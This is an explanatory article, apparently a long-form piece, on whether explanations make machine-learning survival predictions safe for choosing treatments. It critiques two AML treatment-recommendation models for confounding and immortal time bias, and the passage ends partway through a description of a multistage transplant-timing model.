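# Explainable machine learning for treatment decisions: do explanations make survival predictions safe to act on?

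## Survival models, treatment choice and explanations

A survival model predicts how likely a patient is to be alive at each time after a starting point, such as a diagnosis or the first day of a treatment. Medical statisticians have used such models for decades, especially the Cox regression model, and researchers have since added machine-learning methods such as random survival forests and neural networks. Doctors use the predictions to inform patients and plan care, and developers increasingly offer them as aids to choosing a therapy. Few people can follow how a large machine-learning model arrives at a number, so developers often supply an explanation with each prediction, typically a list of the facts about the patient that raised or lowered it. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2025) review these explanation methods in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* and argue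 that decisions as sensitive as medical ones need to be based on interpretable results.

Suppose a 64-year-old woman has a cancer for which her hospital offers two treatments, A and B. Her doctor enters her data into a survival model, which shows a curve that starts at 100% today and falls to 55% after one year and 30% after two. Below the curve is a list of the factors behind the prediction, the largest of which is the spread of the cancer to her liver. To choose between A and B, her doctor needs to know which would improve her survival more. The doctor can't compare the treatments from a single curve, and the list only explains why that curve is low.

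### The survival curve

Write T for the time from today until her death, and x for the data her doctor entered. The survival function is the probability of living beyond time t:

S(t | x) = P(T > t | x)

A value of 0.30 at two years means that, of 100 patients with her data, the model predicts 30 alive at that point. The hazard h(t | x) is the rate of dying at time t among those still alive. Either function determines the other:

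S(t | x) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ h(u | x) du )

With a constant hazard of 0.05 per month, the integral of the hazard is 0.6 after one year and 1.2 after two, so her survival curve falls to exp(−0.6) ≈ 0.55 and then to exp(−1.2) ≈ 0.30. The area under the curve up to a chosen date is the average time that patients like her live before that date. Over the next 24 months, that is about 14 months.

Models learn such curves from past patients, but many patients' dates of death are unknown because they moved away or were still alive when the study ended. This is called censoring, and it means the records give only a minimum survival time for those patients. Suppose a hospital follows ten patients for a year. One dies in month 3, two lose contact in month 5, one dies in month 8, and six are alive at the end. Survival is 80% if the two lost patients are counted as survivors, and 75% (6 of 8) if they are left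 out. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate includes each patient for as long as the hospital had contact. It multiplies the shares of patients still being followed who survived month 3 (9/10) and month 8 (6/7), which gives 77%. This is right only if the two lost patients had the same prospects as those who stayed in contact. Langbein and colleagues point out that marginalised groups often have more censoring, which can make predicted survival too optimistic.

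### Discrimination and calibration

Developers usually report a model's discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients by risk, and its calibration, which is how well its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. For example, a model predicted the risk of dying within a year for five patients. The two who died had predicted risks of 80% and 40%, and the three who lived had predicted risks of 50%, 20% and 10%. Pairing each patient who died with each who lived gives six pairs. In five of them, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk; the exception is the pair with risks of 40% and 50%. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For censored data, analysts use the concordance index,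 a similar measure that counts only pairs in which follow-up shows who died first.

The five risks add up to 2.0, and two patients died, so the predictions are right on average, which is the weakest form of calibration. A more useful form requires that about 10 in every 100 patients given a 10% risk die, and five patients are too few to check this. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

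Dividing all five risks by 100 keeps their order, so the AUC is still 0.83, but the model now predicts 0.02 deaths where two occurred. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a model for ovarian tumours. After such a division, even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would be advised against advanced surgery.

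Real models have milder versions of the same fault. The 2019 paper describes a test of two British heart-risk models on 2 million patients, in which their AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, the model with the lower AUC selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

Predictions for a single person can differ even more. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) compared cardiovascular risk models on the records of 3.6 million patients in England. HealthExec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction* reported that all 19 models performed well across the population. But for patients with a risk of about 10% on a conventional calculator, a random forest predicted risks from 2.9% to 9.2% and a neural network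 from 2.4% to 7.2%. Censoring probably explains part of the gap, since a model that counts patients lost to follow-up as healthy will underestimate risk.

Even an AUC of 0.95 would not show whether A or B is better for the woman. The AUC compares different patients, each under the treatment that patient received, whereas her doctor has to compare her likely survival on A with her likely survival on B. Calibration has the same limit, because it checks predictions against what happened under the treatments doctors gave. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to conclude that a model can aid a decision.

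### Prognosis and treatment effect

Her doctor could be asking how long she will live under usual care, how long she will live if she receives A, or how much longer she will live on A than on B. The ordinary survival curve, S(t | x), answers the first question. It is a prognosis, and it holds if doctors keep choosing treatments as they did for the patients in the data. The second question needs a different curve, Sᴬ(t | x), which describes survival if every patient with her data received A. The answer to the third is the treatment effect, Sᴬ(t | x) − Sᴮ(t | x), and only this difference shows which treatment is better for survival. The effect can change sign over time when a harsh treatment causes deaths early and prevents them later.

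Switching a model's treatment entry from B to A and reading off the change in predicted risk does not reliably show what changing the treatment would do. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a heart-risk model built on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%, which falls to 8% if the entry is changed to "no medication". This does not mean she should stop taking it. Most likely, earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the risk of heart disease. Statisticians call this confounding by indication. Doctors choose treatments according to how ill patients are, which makes the treatment look responsible for the illness.

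More records of the same kind do not solve the problem. As *Prediction under interventions* (2023) explains, once a patient has received one treatment, nobody can observe what would have happened on the other. A randomised trial can compare treatments across groups, because chance decides which treatment each patient receives, but a single trial is usually too small to give reliable answers for patients with a particular combination of features. Without randomisation, analysts need data on everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

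Even with perfect data, a strong predictor of death may be useless for choosing a treatment. The four patients below are invented, and the figures are their true chances of being alive in two years.

| Patient | Spread to liver | Gene variant | Alive on A | Alive on B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 90% | 80% | A |
| 2 | yes | no | 20% | 10% | A |
| 3 | no | yes | 80% | 90% | B |
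| 4 | yes | yes | 10% | 20% | B |

Liver spread lowers survival by 70 percentage points under either treatment, so it doesn't change which one is better. The gene variant reverses which treatment is better. Suppose a large hospital has equal numbers of all four types of patient, and its doctors have given A to half of each type and B to the rest. A model that ignores treatment would predict 85% survival for patients 1 and 3 and 15% for patients 2 and 4. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.85. But the variant would not improve its predictions, because the gain on one treatment cancels the loss on the other. A developer who wanted fewer inputs would therefore remove the variant, even though it determines which treatment a patient should get.

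Prognosis can still matter to a treatment decision. Suppose trials have shown that a drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter whatever the starting risk. It would save 10 in 100 patients whose risk is 40% and 1 in 100 whose risk is 4%, so the side effects may be worth bearing only for the first group. This is a good argument for risk scores, but the treatment effect has to come from the trials, and the score has to predict the risk without the drug. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) compares four ways of defining a predicted risk and concludes that only the untreated risk can inform the decision to start a treatment.

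Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, argue that critics overstate their case when they say prediction models without a causal basis may be futile or harmful, because such models aim to predict an outcome, not to establish what an intervention would change. This argument is fair when users want a prognosis, for instance to plan care, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose between treatments A and B.

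### Kinds of explanation

People can read some models directly. In a Cox model, each input has one coefficient b, and eᵇ is the hazard ratio. If b = 0.69, patients who have the feature die at about twice the rate of those who lack it, other inputs being equal. People can also read an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one learned curve per input plus some pairwise terms. They can't directly read a forest of several hundred decision trees, so analysts have to add an explanation afterwards.

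One such method, SurvLIME, generates artificial patients similar to the real one and collects the opaque model's prediction for each. It then fits a small Cox model to those predictions, giving the most similar patients the most weight. The doctor sees the small model's coefficients. This model only approximates the opaque one, and Langbein and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on how the artificial patients are generated. Other methods produce a feature attribution, a number for each input that measures how much it moved the prediction from a reference value. The SHAP family does this with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

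Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction, for example by redrawing a single patient's curve with one input changed and the rest fixed. A global explanation summarises the whole model, for example by averaging those redrawn curves over all patients, or by shuffling one input among patients and measuring how much the predictions worsen. Averages can mislead by hiding differences between patients. If the model for the four invented patients did include treatment, the average curve for the gene variant would be flat, while the individual curves would fall for patients on A and rise for patients on B.

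For the model that ignores treatment, a correct attribution for patient 4 assigns minus 35 percentage points to liver spread and zero to the gene variant, relative to the hospital's average survival of 50%. These numbers describe the model accurately, but a doctor who used them to choose a treatment would focus on liver spread and overlook the variant.

Some explanations are easy to misread as causal claims. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would produce a better prediction. The developers of one version for survival models gave the example of a treatment that failed because the dose was one tablet, when three would have lengthened the predicted time to the required value. Langbein and colleagues consider that causal conclusion highly questionable, because the method searches the model and not the patient's biology. An explanation of the difference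 Sᴬ − Sᴮ would be relevant to treatment choice, but someone must first estimate that difference credibly.

### What "safe enough" could mean

The claim that an explanation makes a model safe enough to use can mean that the model is sound, that clinicians detect its errors, or that patients have better outcomes. A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting another, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

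A sound model uses suitable data and methods and predicts the quantity its users need. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool for assessing the quality, risk of bias and applicability of prediction models. For treatment choice, van Geloven and colleagues want developers to specify the decision in advance and predict the outcome under each option. Explanations can help check whether a model is sound. Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with a treatment that helps at first and harms later, then fitted a Cox model and a random survival forest. The two models had similar prediction errors, but plots of their predictions showed that only the forest had captured the reversal. However, the researchers already knew the true treatment effect because they had built it into the simulation.

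A clinician has to notice when the model's prediction is wrong for a particular patient, and still follow the model when it is right. An explanation might reveal an error by listing an implausible reason, but a plausible reason might make bad advice more convincing and strengthen automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. Only experiments that give clinicians some wrong advice can show which happens.

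In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) regard the cluster randomised trial as the ultimate test of a model's effect on patient outcomes. Researchers randomly assign groups of clinicians to work with or without the model, then compare how their patients fare. A cheaper check uses an existing trial of A against B and averages the outcomes of patients whose random assignment matched what the model would have advised. Monitoring accuracy after launch cannot replace these tests, because van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can keep good discrimination while its use harms patients. The cluster trial measures the average effect of giving doctors access to the model, including the times they ignore it. It does not directly test whether the benefit predicted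 for one woman on A was correct, and data from trials that randomise individual patients are better for that purpose.

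## Acute myeloid leukaemia: an explainable model that recommends treatment intensity

A Brazilian research group has built two systems that predict survival in acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and recommend one of four categories of treatment. *An explainable model to support the decision about the therapy protocol* (Almeida, Castro and colleagues, 2023) uses an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of model that people can read directly. *A decision support system to recommend appropriate therapy protocol for AML patients* (Castro, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) replaces the EBM with three other models that vote. The group concludes in both papers that doctors can use the system safely.

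### The disease and the four treatments

In acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), immature blood cells called blasts build up in the bone marrow and the blood. The marrow then makes too few normal blood cells, so patients suffer from infections, bleeding and fatigue. *Leucemia Mieloide Aguda*, a care guide from the Brazilian hospital Einstein, gives a median age at diagnosis of 65. Almeida and colleagues report an average survival of 12 to 18 months.

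Patients who are strong enough usually start with intensive chemotherapy, typically seven days of cytarabine combined with three days of an anthracycline. The aim is remission, in which the visible signs of leukaemia disappear. Patients who reach remission then need further chemotherapy or a transplant of blood stem cells to prevent a relapse. A transplant from a donor lowers the risk of relapse, but its complications can be fatal. Patients who are too old or too ill for intensive chemotherapy receive milder drugs.

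Doctors guide these choices with the risk groups of the European LeukemiaNet (ELN), a network of leukaemia specialists. The ELN sorts patients by chromosome changes and gene mutations into favourable, intermediate and adverse risk. Favourable-risk patients usually respond well to chemotherapy, but adverse-risk patients often don't, so doctors consider a transplant for them. Almeida and colleagues object that most patients fall into the intermediate group, where the right treatment is unclear and doctors lose time ordering more tests. They also object that the groups don't account for age.

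The group wanted a model that could fill this gap. Specialists sorted the treatments in the patient records into four categories:

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Target | A drug that inhibits a particular mutation, gene or protein |
| Regular | Any classical chemotherapy |
| Low intensity | Palliative, non-targeted therapy, generally for elderly patients |
| High intensity | Chemotherapy followed by a stem cell transplant |

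### From 872 samples to 272 patients

The records came from two public databases, The Cancer Genome Atlas (200 samples from 200 patients) and Oregon Health and Science University (672 samples from 562 patients). Almeida and colleagues excluded children, duplicates, patients with few blasts in the marrow and patients without a recorded survival time. They also excluded samples whose test and treatment data were not compatible. This left 272 patients, of whom 100 were alive and 172 had died. The models learned to predict whether a patient was labelled "living" or "deceased".

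Each patient had three sets of data. The clinical set had ten inputs, including age, white blood cell count, ELN risk group and treatment category. The second set recorded mutations, and the third recorded gene expression, or how active each gene is in the patient's cells. In the 2023 study, treatment category was an input in all three sets.

The expression data covered 14,712 genes, about 54 for every patient. With so many candidates, some will match the outcome by chance. Even if no gene were related to survival, a test that wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant genes would accept about 147. Almeida and colleagues narrowed the list to 22 genes by fitting a linear classifier with a penalty that forces most of its weights to exactly zero. The researchers say they left the test patients out of this selection, which is the right precaution, because a gene chosen using the test patients will look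 more predictive in them than it would in new patients.

One of the 22 is XIST, a gene that is active almost only in cells with more than one X chromosome. Its expression therefore mostly indicates the patient's sex, which the clinical data already include. Including XIST may improve predictions, but a doctor who saw it in a list of reasons could easily mistake it for a finding about leukaemia.

The researchers tested mutations in 281 genes one by one for an association with survival, at the usual 5% significance level. Two genes passed, TP53 and PHF6. Chance alone could have produced up to about 14 such results, though many mutations were probably too rare to reach significance. Other studies of AML strongly support the association for TP53. The researchers then added 14 genes that earlier studies had highlighted.

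### How an explainable boosting machine works

An EBM adds up separate contributions from the inputs. If p is the predicted probability that the patient is alive, then

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼₖ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of survival, which is 0 when p is 50% and rises as p rises. β₀ is the starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fⱼₖ is a table for a pair of inputs, such as age and treatment. A model without the pairwise tables is purely additive.

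Training begins with a flat curve for each input. The algorithm takes the first input, fits a very small decision tree to the model's remaining errors, and adds a fraction of that tree to the input's curve. It then moves to the next input, and repeats the cycle many times. Since each tree uses only one input, all the trees for age add up to one curve that anyone can plot. The algorithm can then look for pairs of inputs that improve the fit further.

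With 100 living patients and 172 deceased, a natural starting value is log(100/172), or −0.54, which corresponds to 37% survival. Suppose a patient's age contributes +0.9, her white blood cell count −0.3 and her lack of a TP53 mutation +0.1. Adding these to the starting value gives 0.16, so her predicted survival is 54%. These contributions are the explanation, and they are exact, unlike those of SurvLIME.

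Almeida and colleagues show such contributions for two test patients, one for each outcome, both of whom the model classified correctly. They show none for a patient it misclassified, though that case would tell a doctor more about whether explanations expose errors.

### Results on 28 patients

The group trained seven EBMs, one on each set of data and one on each combination, using 80% of the patients. It used another 10% to choose models and inputs, and the last 10%, or 28 patients, for the final test. The published accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of correct predictions out of 28, and the other scores are consistent with a test group of 18 patients who had died and 10 who were alive.

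| Data used | Correct out of 28 | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 16 | 0.53 |
| Mutations | 18 | 0.63 |
| Expression | 24 | 0.84 |
| Clinical and mutations | 19 | 0.64 |
| Clinical and expression | 22 | 0.74 |
| Mutations and expression | 23 | 0.79 |
| All three | 22 | 0.74 |
| *Predicting death for everyone* | *18* | *0.50* |

The clinical model was right less often than a rule that predicts death for everyone. The expression model did much better, with correct predictions for 24 of 28 patients, but with so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 69% to 94%.

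The same uncertainty applies to the group's remark that the best-known leukaemia genes, surprisingly, do not seem strongly associated with outcomes. The best model from an earlier round of training, which used only those genes, classified 19 of 28 patients correctly, with an interval of about 49% to 82%. A test on 28 patients is too small to overturn what much larger studies have found about such genes.

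The group seems to have computed the reported AUCs from yes-or-no predictions, which discards the ranking of patients by risk. The expression model's AUC of 0.84 equals the average of 16/18 and 8/10, the shares of deceased and living patients it classified correctly, and the other AUCs in the table fit the same calculation. Neither paper reports calibration, although the recommendation depends on comparing predicted chances of survival.

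### The recommendation step

To recommend a treatment, the system enters each of the four treatment categories into the model in turn and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Almeida and colleagues say this choice optimises survival time, but the model predicts only the label "living" or "deceased".

Van Geloven and colleagues warned about this same procedure in the case of the woman on blood-pressure medication. The test results can't rule out the problem in the leukaemia model. Predictions for 28 patients under four treatments make 112 predictions, but only the 28 for the treatments that patients received can be checked against the records. The model could be highly accurate on those 28 and still give bad advice about the other 84.

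A purely additive model has a further problem. It ranks the treatments in the same order for every patient. Write c(x) for the sum of all contributions except that of treatment, and f(t) for the contribution of treatment t. The log-odds of survival are c(x) + f(t), so the difference between treatments A and B is

[ c(x) + f(A) ] − [ c(x) + f(B) ] = f(A) − f(B)

The patient's data have dropped out. Converting log-odds into probabilities doesn't change the order, because a higher value always gives a higher probability.

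In the following invented example, everything except treatment adds up to +0.6 for a 35-year-old and −1.6 for a 75-year-old.

| Treatment | Contribution | 35-year-old alive | 75-year-old alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| High intensity | +0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| Regular | +0.1 | 67% | 18% |
| Target | 0.0 | 65% | 17% |
| Low intensity | −0.8 | 45% | 8% |

The model recommends a transplant for both patients. Each gets an individual prediction and list of reasons, so the advice looks personal, but the model would recommend high-intensity treatment for any patient. The predicted gain in percentage points varies between patients, and a doctor could weigh it against side effects. The recommendation step ignores both and picks the treatment with the best prediction.

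The model can recommend different treatments for different patients only if it has a pairwise term that includes treatment. Suppose such a term subtracts 0.9 for patients over 70 who have a transplant. The 75-year-old's predicted survival on high intensity then falls to 12%, and regular therapy ranks first. InterpretML, the software library the group used, can add pairwise terms automatically, so the fitted models may contain some. In the text, Almeida and colleagues mention interactions only when describing how they measured importance, and they name none that involves treatment.

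Such a term would also need data to support it. The group trained its models on about 217 patients, spread over four treatments. To learn how a transplant affects people over 70, a model needs data on enough people over 70 who had one and enough similar people who did not. Doctors seldom offer transplants to the oldest and frailest patients, so there is probably almost no data on the combinations of patient and treatment that matter most for individual advice.

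### Why low-intensity therapy looks harmful

Low-intensity therapy was the most influential input in the clinical EBM, ahead of age, high-intensity therapy and the ELN risk group. Castro and colleagues report that most patients who received low-intensity therapy died, and that doctors commonly choose it for patients in the terminal stage of the disease. Many of these patients would have died early on any treatment, so their deaths are weak evidence of the therapy's effect.

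This is confounding by indication, and it can make the better treatment look worse. Suppose a hospital treats 100 fit patients and 100 frail ones, and that within each group, chance decides who gets which treatment. Regular chemotherapy is better for the fit patients, and low-intensity therapy is better for the frail ones. Doctors mostly match treatment to fitness:

| Patients | Alive after regular therapy | Alive after low-intensity therapy |
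|---|---|---|
| Fit | 54 of 90 (60%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Frail | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| All | 55 of 100 (55%) | 23 of 100 (23%) |

A model without data on frailty can learn only from the bottom row. It would assign a large negative contribution to low-intensity therapy and recommend regular chemotherapy for everyone, which would halve the survival of the frail patients. Its explanation would show the negative contribution correctly, but a doctor could read it as a warning against low-intensity therapy, although the number mostly reflects how ill the patients were.

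A model that includes fitness can separate the two. The clinical set has age, blood counts and genetic risk, which are related to fitness, but nothing on heart or kidney function, other illnesses or how well the patient copes with daily life. The expression model's only inputs are 22 genes and the treatment category, so a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old with the same gene activity would get the same recommendation. Almeida and colleagues criticise the ELN groups for leaving out age, but their most accurate model also leaves it out.

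The clinical model's list of influential inputs is even harder to interpret because the model was right for only 16 of 28 patients. The importance scores measure how much each input moves predictions on the training data, and a model can rely heavily on an input without predicting new patients well. Almeida and colleagues note that age and ELN risk, which are both on the list, are known to affect outcomes, but their presence there does not confirm that the model has learned something real.

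### Why transplants look beneficial

The definition of high-intensity therapy creates a different bias. It includes only patients who had a transplant after chemotherapy. Doctors usually need several weeks or months to achieve remission, find a donor and prepare the patient. Patients who die during that time are recorded as having had only chemotherapy.

Suppose 200 patients start chemotherapy, and doctors plan a transplant after four months for 100 of them and no transplant for the other 100. Suppose the transplant has no effect. In each group, 30 patients die in the first four months and 35 are alive after two years, so two-year survival is 35% under either plan.

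If a researcher sorts these patients by the treatment they actually received, the transplant appears to raise two-year survival from 27% to 50%, even though it has no effect. The high-intensity group consists of the 70 patients who lived long enough for a transplant, and 35 of them (50%) are alive after two years. The regular group has 130 patients, including the 30 who died while waiting, and 35 of them (27%) are alive.

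Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. The transplanted patients were "immortal" for the first four months because anyone who died in that time was counted in the other group. Researchers can avoid the bias by comparing patients according to the treatment planned at the start, or by comparing only patients who are alive and in remission when doctors choose the treatment. The leukaemia knowledge bank, an earlier and larger project, models the stages of the disease separately, partly for this reason.

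Almeida and colleagues do not describe any such correction. They state that their 172 deceased patients died before, during or after treatment, but a planned treatment can't have helped or harmed someone who died before it began. A doctor treating a newly diagnosed patient also can't choose "high intensity" as the study defines it, because the doctor can only plan a transplant, which may not go ahead.

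Both biases favour aggressive treatment. Low-intensity therapy looks worse than it is because doctors give it to the frailest patients, and transplants look better than they are because patients have to survive long enough to have one. An additive model with these contributions would recommend the most aggressive treatment for everybody. A frail 80-year-old could then die from complications of a treatment that no haematologist would have proposed.

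### "Living" and "deceased"

Another problem is that the outcome label ignores time. A patient who was alive two months after diagnosis and then lost contact with the hospital is labelled "living", while one who died after six years is labelled "deceased", so the models learn to treat the first patient as the success. This is a crude way to handle censoring. The group excluded patients without a recorded survival time, but did not use the survival times to train the models.

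The two databases may make this worse. They come from studies published in 2013 and 2018, so one set of patients may have had longer follow-up, which means more recorded deaths. The gene expression measurements also come from different laboratories, which can report different levels for the same gene. If both differences are present, a gene unrelated to the disease could help a model identify which database a patient came from, and therefore whether the label is more likely to be "deceased". Neither paper describes correcting for differences between laboratories or testing on each database separately. Training on one database and testing on the other would be a simple way to check for this problem.

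### The 2024 ensemble

Castro and colleagues replaced the EBM with a combination of three models. They trained three standard types of model on each of the three sets of data and kept the best for each: a logistic regression for the clinical data, a random forest for expression and a third model for mutations. A weighted vote of these three predicts whether the patient will live or die, with more weight given to models with better validation scores. As before, the system repeats the prediction for all four treatments and recommends the best.

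The ensemble classified 25 of 28 test patients correctly (89%, 95% confidence interval about 73% to 96%). Its scores fit 15 of 15 correct for one outcome and 10 of 13 for the other. The best single model, the random forest for expression, had an accuracy of 79%. However, the single models' accuracies fit a test group of 24 patients, not 28, which would mean the forest classified 19 correctly (95% confidence interval about 60% to 91%). The difference can't be clearly credited to the ensemble's vote, because the comparison seems to involve somewhat different patients and the intervals overlap widely.

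The 22 genes are also the same as in 2023, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had repeated the selection from 14,712 genes on a different random set of patients. The test groups do seem to differ, since the 2023 scores fit 18 deceased and 10 living patients, while the ensemble's scores fit 15 and 13. If the researchers reused the 2023 gene list, the new test group probably included some patients whose data had helped to select the genes, and 25 out of 28 is too optimistic.

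For treatment choice, a model's inputs matter more than its accuracy. All three sets of data in the 2023 study included the treatment category, but in the 2024 study only the clinical set lists it. The 22 inputs in the expression set and the 10 in the mutation set are all genes. If these lists are complete, changing the treatment can change only the clinical logistic regression's predictions.

If the expression and mutation models agree that a patient will live, their votes are the same under all four treatments, and together they outvote the clinical model unless its weight exceeds the sum of theirs. The published scores are too similar for that, because under the group's formula they would give weights of about 7 for the clinical model, 7 for mutations and 9 or 10 for expression. The ensemble then predicts "living" for all four treatments, which gives no basis for choosing between them.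 If the two genetic models disagree, the clinical model's vote determines the prediction. But a logistic regression without interaction terms is additive, so it ranks the treatments in the same order for every patient.

The system might instead compare weighted probabilities, as one of the paper's descriptions suggests. The genetic models would then add the same amount to all four totals, so the clinical model alone would again determine the ranking. On this reading, the patient's genes affect whether the system predicts that she will survive, but not which treatment it ranks highest.

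The list of inputs could be incomplete, because Castro and colleagues say in general terms that their models predict the outcome from the chosen treatment intensity. If the random forest did include treatment, its trees could combine it with genes and produce different rankings for different patients. Those rankings would still have both biases, since the ensemble learned from the same 272 patients and four categories.

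### Plausible stories about genes

Almeida and colleagues describe three of the most influential genes, KIAA0141, MICALL2 and SLC9A2, as new to AML research. They write that SLC9A2's role in cancer is not fully understood, but that some studies have suggested links to colorectal, breast and gastric cancer.

The paper's table of inputs lists SLC29A2, not SLC9A2, and its conclusion has a third version, SLC92A. Only SLC9A2 and SLC29A2 are real genes. SLC9A2 codes for a protein that exchanges sodium for hydrogen ions, while SLC29A2 codes for one that transports building blocks of DNA into cells. Since the 2024 paper also lists SLC29A2, the researchers probably confused the two similar names and then looked up the wrong gene.

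Castro and colleagues discuss the right gene, SLC29A2, and cite work in which high levels of it at diagnosis went with a poorer response to the first round of chemotherapy. This is better evidence, because it comes from patients with AML. But the earlier paragraph was also plausible, even though it was about a gene the model had never used. Researchers have published so much on genes and cancer that they can find a possible link for almost any gene. A doctor who finds an explanation convincing because the genes "make sense" should bear this in mind, although we can't tell from one mix-up how often such stories mislead people.

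The discussion of PHF6 is inconsistent too. Almeida and colleagues first cite studies that found frequent PHF6 mutations in adverse-risk AML and describe the gene as a potential prognostic marker, but later write that, to their knowledge, no study has associated it with predicting outcomes in AML.

In the 2024 paper, Castro and colleagues partly checked the three genes by comparing survival between patients with high and low expression, in an analysis that included 577 people with AML. They used a ROC curve to choose the cutoff between high and low expression that best separated the outcomes. If they used the same patients to choose the cutoff and to compare survival, the difference will look larger than it is. Even a reliable difference would show only that the gene predicts survival, as liver spread did for the four invented patients, and not which treatment is best.

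### The safety claim and the use of a readable model

Almeida and colleagues write that their results "indicate that it is possible to use it to support the specialists' decisions safely", and they mention explainability in the same sentence. Castro and colleagues base their version of the claim on improved scores and precision above 90%. They call explainability desirable and say that two of their methods produce models that "can be somehow explained". Castro's dissertation, *Sistema de suporte à decisão para a escolha do protocolo terapêutico* (2023), more cautiously calls the system promising and says it may contribute to longer survival. LaSID's *New paper*, the laboratory's announcement of the 2024 article, presents the system as designed to revolutionise treatment planning.

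Neither the scores nor the explanations justify the word "safely". The scores cover only the treatments that doctors chose, and neither paper reports testing the system with doctors or comparing patients who received the recommended treatment with similar patients who did not.

Castro and colleagues name two main limitations. Public data are too scarce to train more sophisticated models, and at least 75% of the samples came from white patients, so the system may work less well for others. Both are fair, but the researchers do not list the way doctors chose treatments as a limitation, even though they describe it in the same paper. Those choices bias the differences between treatments, and more data of the same kind would only make the estimates of these biased differences more precise.

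The readable form of the 2023 model is still useful. A haematologist who sees low-intensity therapy at the top of the list can recognise a treatment that mostly goes to dying patients and ask what the number means. With a neural network that gave only a recommendation, the same bias could remain hidden. A reader can also check whether the EBM has any pairwise terms with treatment. If it has none, its advice is the same for everyone. In a pneumonia study described in a later section, researchers used a readable model in this way and found a dangerous pattern before anyone relied on it.

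To do this, the reader has to know how doctors choose treatments, when transplants happen and what the records leave out, none of which appears among the contributions for an individual patient. If the expression model remains accurate in a larger group of new patients, someone with that knowledge could use it for prognosis alone and take the treatment effects from randomised trials.

Castro and colleagues plan to assess their system in a real-world setting. Before that, they could run the cheaper check that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe, using data from a completed trial. The trial would need to have randomised patients with AML between two of the four treatment categories and stored samples for gene analysis. If following the system's advice would not have improved survival in that trial, there would be little reason to try it on new patients.

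## Acute myeloid leukaemia: a model that compares transplant now with transplant later

When chemotherapy brings acute myeloid leukaemia into remission, doctors have to decide whether to offer a donor transplant straight away or save it in case the leukaemia returns. Gerstung, Papaemmanuil and colleagues (2017) built a survival model for this decision in *Precision oncology for acute myeloid leukemia using a knowledge bank approach*. Their "knowledge bank" is a database of the genetic data, treatments and outcomes of 1,540 adults from three German-Austrian trials of intensive treatment. It has more than five times as many patients as the Brazilian group had.

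Gerstung and colleagues cite a death rate of up to 20–25% within three months of a transplant, and a further 30% risk of debilitating long-term illness. But relapse is more common among patients who wait, and doctors can save at most a fifth of those who relapse. Gale, Phillips and Lazarus (2024), in *A modest proposal to the transplant publik to prevent harm to people*, point out that chemotherapy has already cured some patients in first remission. A transplant can only harm these patients, but they are hard to identify.

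### How the multistage model works

A multistage model follows patients from one state to another. In the knowledge bank, patients who start treatment either reach remission or die without reaching it. From remission, they either relapse or die without relapsing, mostly because of the treatment. After a relapse, the only further step in the model is death.

The researchers fitted a separate Cox model to each of these five steps, using 231 variables that include mutations, chromosome changes, age, blood counts and treatment. Many mutations are rare, which makes their effects hard to estimate. The researchers kept them all in the model but shrank their estimated effects towards zero where the evidence was weak. Age, general fitness and blood counts mattered most for early deaths and deaths in remission, while genetic changes mattered most for remission and relapse.

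For a patient who has just reached remission, write h_R for the rate of relapse and h_N for the rate of death without a relapse. The probability of still being in first remission at time t is

P(t) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ [ h_R(u) + h_N(u) ] du )

The patient may also have relapsed and still be alive. If G(s) is the probability of living for a time s after a relapse, total survival in a simple version of the model is

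S(t) = P(t) + ∫₀ᵗ P(u) h_R(u) G(t − u) du

The integral multiplies the relapses at each time u by the chance of living from then until t. To compare the two plans, the researchers calculate S(t) once with a transplant in first remission and once with chemotherapy and a transplant after relapse.

This structure avoids a problem with the purely additive model in the previous section, which ranks treatments in the same order for everyone. Suppose a transplant cuts every patient's relapse rate by 60% and quadruples their rate of death without a relapse. The two patients below are invented, and for simplicity the table counts only people still in first remission after three years.

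| Patient | Relapses per year | Other deaths per year | In remission, chemotherapy | In remission, transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and fit, aggressive leukaemia | 0.40 | 0.01 | 29% | 55% |
| Older and frail, milder leukaemia | 0.10 | 0.05 | 64% | 49% |

The transplant helps the first patient and harms the second, although it multiplies their rates by the same factors. It helps when the relapse rate falls by more (0.6 h_R) than the rate of other deaths rises (3 h_N), so the patient's relapse rate must be more than five times the rate of other deaths.

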